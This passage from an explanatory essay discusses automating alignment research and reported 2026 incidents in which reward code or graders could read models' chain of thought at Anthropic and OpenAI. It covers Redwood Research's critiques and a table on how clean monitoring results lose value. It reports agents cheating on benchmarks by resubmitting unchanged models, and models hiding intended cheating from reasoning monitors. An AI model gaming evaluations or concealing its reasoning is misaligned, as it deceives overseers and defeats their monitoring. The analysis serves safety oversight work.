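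Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the agents' code and reviewed the suspected cheating, so a mistake it can't recognize could have passed every stage.

This reply doesn't refute most of the argument. Chen and colleagues accept that their benchmarks are only indirect measures and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to begin with benchmarked work like this while people still judge what the scores mean. The two groups therefore disagree less about the danger than about how much useful research can avoid it.

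In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already challenged the premise about human judgment more broadly. He thinks that much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. Researchers can also experiment on AI models faster than on brains or cells, and can inspect a model's internal workings. He would therefore automate this empirical research first and use it to improve how everything else is checked. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists who don't work on string theory could use the AI to reach those results.

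Carlsmith doesn't reject the other premises. He grants that a flawed safety assessment may leave no chance to try again, whereas a failed attempt to make a model more capable usually wastes only time and money. He also grants that fitting varied evidence into one assessment is partly conceptual work, which people are much worse at judging. The good record of physics and biology came largely from correcting errors over time. Experiments on weaker models can provide some of that correction before a dangerous system exists, but someone must still judge whether the findings apply to stronger models.

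Another commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues disagreed that people would trust the assessment. The commenter argued that people who know AI-written research contains errors will give it less weight, so millions of AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. The main harm would then be lost productivity, as happened with the team that did not use its agents' unchecked results.

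But people often discount evidence by the wrong amount, and even discounting it correctly protects them only if they would be cautious without it. A decision maker who already believes a system is safe and gives little weight to new evidence will deploy the system anyway, and may also dismiss a correct warning.

A third commenter, who tests machines such as robots, thought the hard part of the assessment was smaller than Bowkis and colleagues suggest, because engineers can list the situations that matter and measure how many of them a test has covered. This part of the assessment then no longer depends on overall judgment. But the commenter accepted that measuring coverage can't establish whether a test is relevant to alignment or how to combine connected evidence.

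### Reasoning that reached the reward signal

Two disclosures in 2026 partly test these premises. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or CoT, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. Developers try to keep it from affecting the model's rewards in training, because otherwise the model can get more reward by leaving out incriminating thoughts without behaving any better. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training against bad intentions in the reasoning hid a model's cheating but did not remove it.

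Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that this safeguard had failed for Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error let the reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes covered office tasks, the use of graphical interfaces, and some science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

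Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The company also found errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that none of these errors posed a significant risk with this model, but that the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

Anthropic reported that the reasoning had sometimes reached preference models, which rate responses for overall quality. Such a model could lower the score of a response whose reasoning included a plan to cheat, so the error could have affected the reward even for an office task. One reader argued that it could have had no effect, because the reward for such a task depends on whether the model did the task, not on what it wrote beforehand. That would be true if the reward came from a program that checks only the final file.

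### How a clean test result loses its value

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden harmful goal. The team reads the model's reasoning in 1,000 test episodes and finds no mention of such a goal. How reassuring this is depends on how often a model with such a goal would mention it. The table assumes that the episodes are independent and that a model without such a goal never mentions one.

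| How often a model with the goal mentions it | Chance of no mention in 1,000 episodes | Probability of the goal after finding no mention |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of episodes | 0.004% | 0.0005% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 9.1% |

The team sees zero mentions in every row. That result nearly rules out a hidden goal in the first row but provides almost no information in the last. A training error that moved a model from the first row to the last would change no visible score, and the model could be just as good at its tasks. The team would be mistaken if it interpreted the zero as though the first row still applied.

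One bug can weaken several pieces of evidence that look separate. Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview rested partly on similar earlier models having shown no signs of consistently pursuing harmful goals, and partly on monitoring of the training. Anthropic described these lines of evidence as independent. But Opus 4.6, one of those earlier models, had the same error, so the bug could weaken both lines wherever they rely on written reasoning. Developers also train new models partly on text from older ones, so a habit of leaving things out could persist after the bug is fixed.

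### Redwood Research's criticism

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) praises Anthropic for disclosing the error but criticizes it for letting the error happen again. A separate mistake had already exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples during the training of Opus 4.6, and Redwood thinks Anthropic should have changed its procedures in response.

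Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 random episodes all miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward stays the same. It estimates that noticing the error should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable procedure for catching such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

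These estimates count against part of Bowkis and colleagues' argument. The error persisted through several model releases, as they would expect from their premise about late correction. But finding it required no difficult judgment, because it was an ordinary silent bug with a clear right answer. The incident is also not evidence that errors are harder to find in AI-run research. One reader asked whether Claude had written the faulty code, but got no answer.

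The error's effect on the models remains disputed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood believes that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, but he attributes this mostly to other features of their training. Another reader pointed to Claude Opus 4.8, where the error affected far fewer episodes than the 7.8% affected in Opus 4.7. Two tests related to monitoring showed no significant change between these two models. Either the error had little effect, or the tests were not sensitive enough to detect it.

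### A similar error at OpenAI

OpenAI built a system to search its past training runs for the same kind of error and found that language models grading responses had been able to read the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found no clear harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) mostly agrees, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have caused.

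The remaining concern is that the tests could miss a small effect. OpenAI found that a grader that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as those graders agreed with each other. But two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree in 3% of cases, so the comparison could miss an effect that changed 1% of scores. Such an effect could still matter because training is so extensive. The reviewer guessed at a run of ten trillion tokens, of which 1.5% had exposed reasoning. If that reasoning changed 1% of the scores, it would affect up to 1.5 billion tokens.

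OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately let the reasoning affect the reward. All but one exposed more samples than the accidental errors had in any released model, and the measured properties of the reasoning did not change substantially. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties, but thought that rare admissions of a harmful goal might disappear sooner. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the error had suppressed such admissions, and asked OpenAI to repeat the experiments with admissions of that kind.
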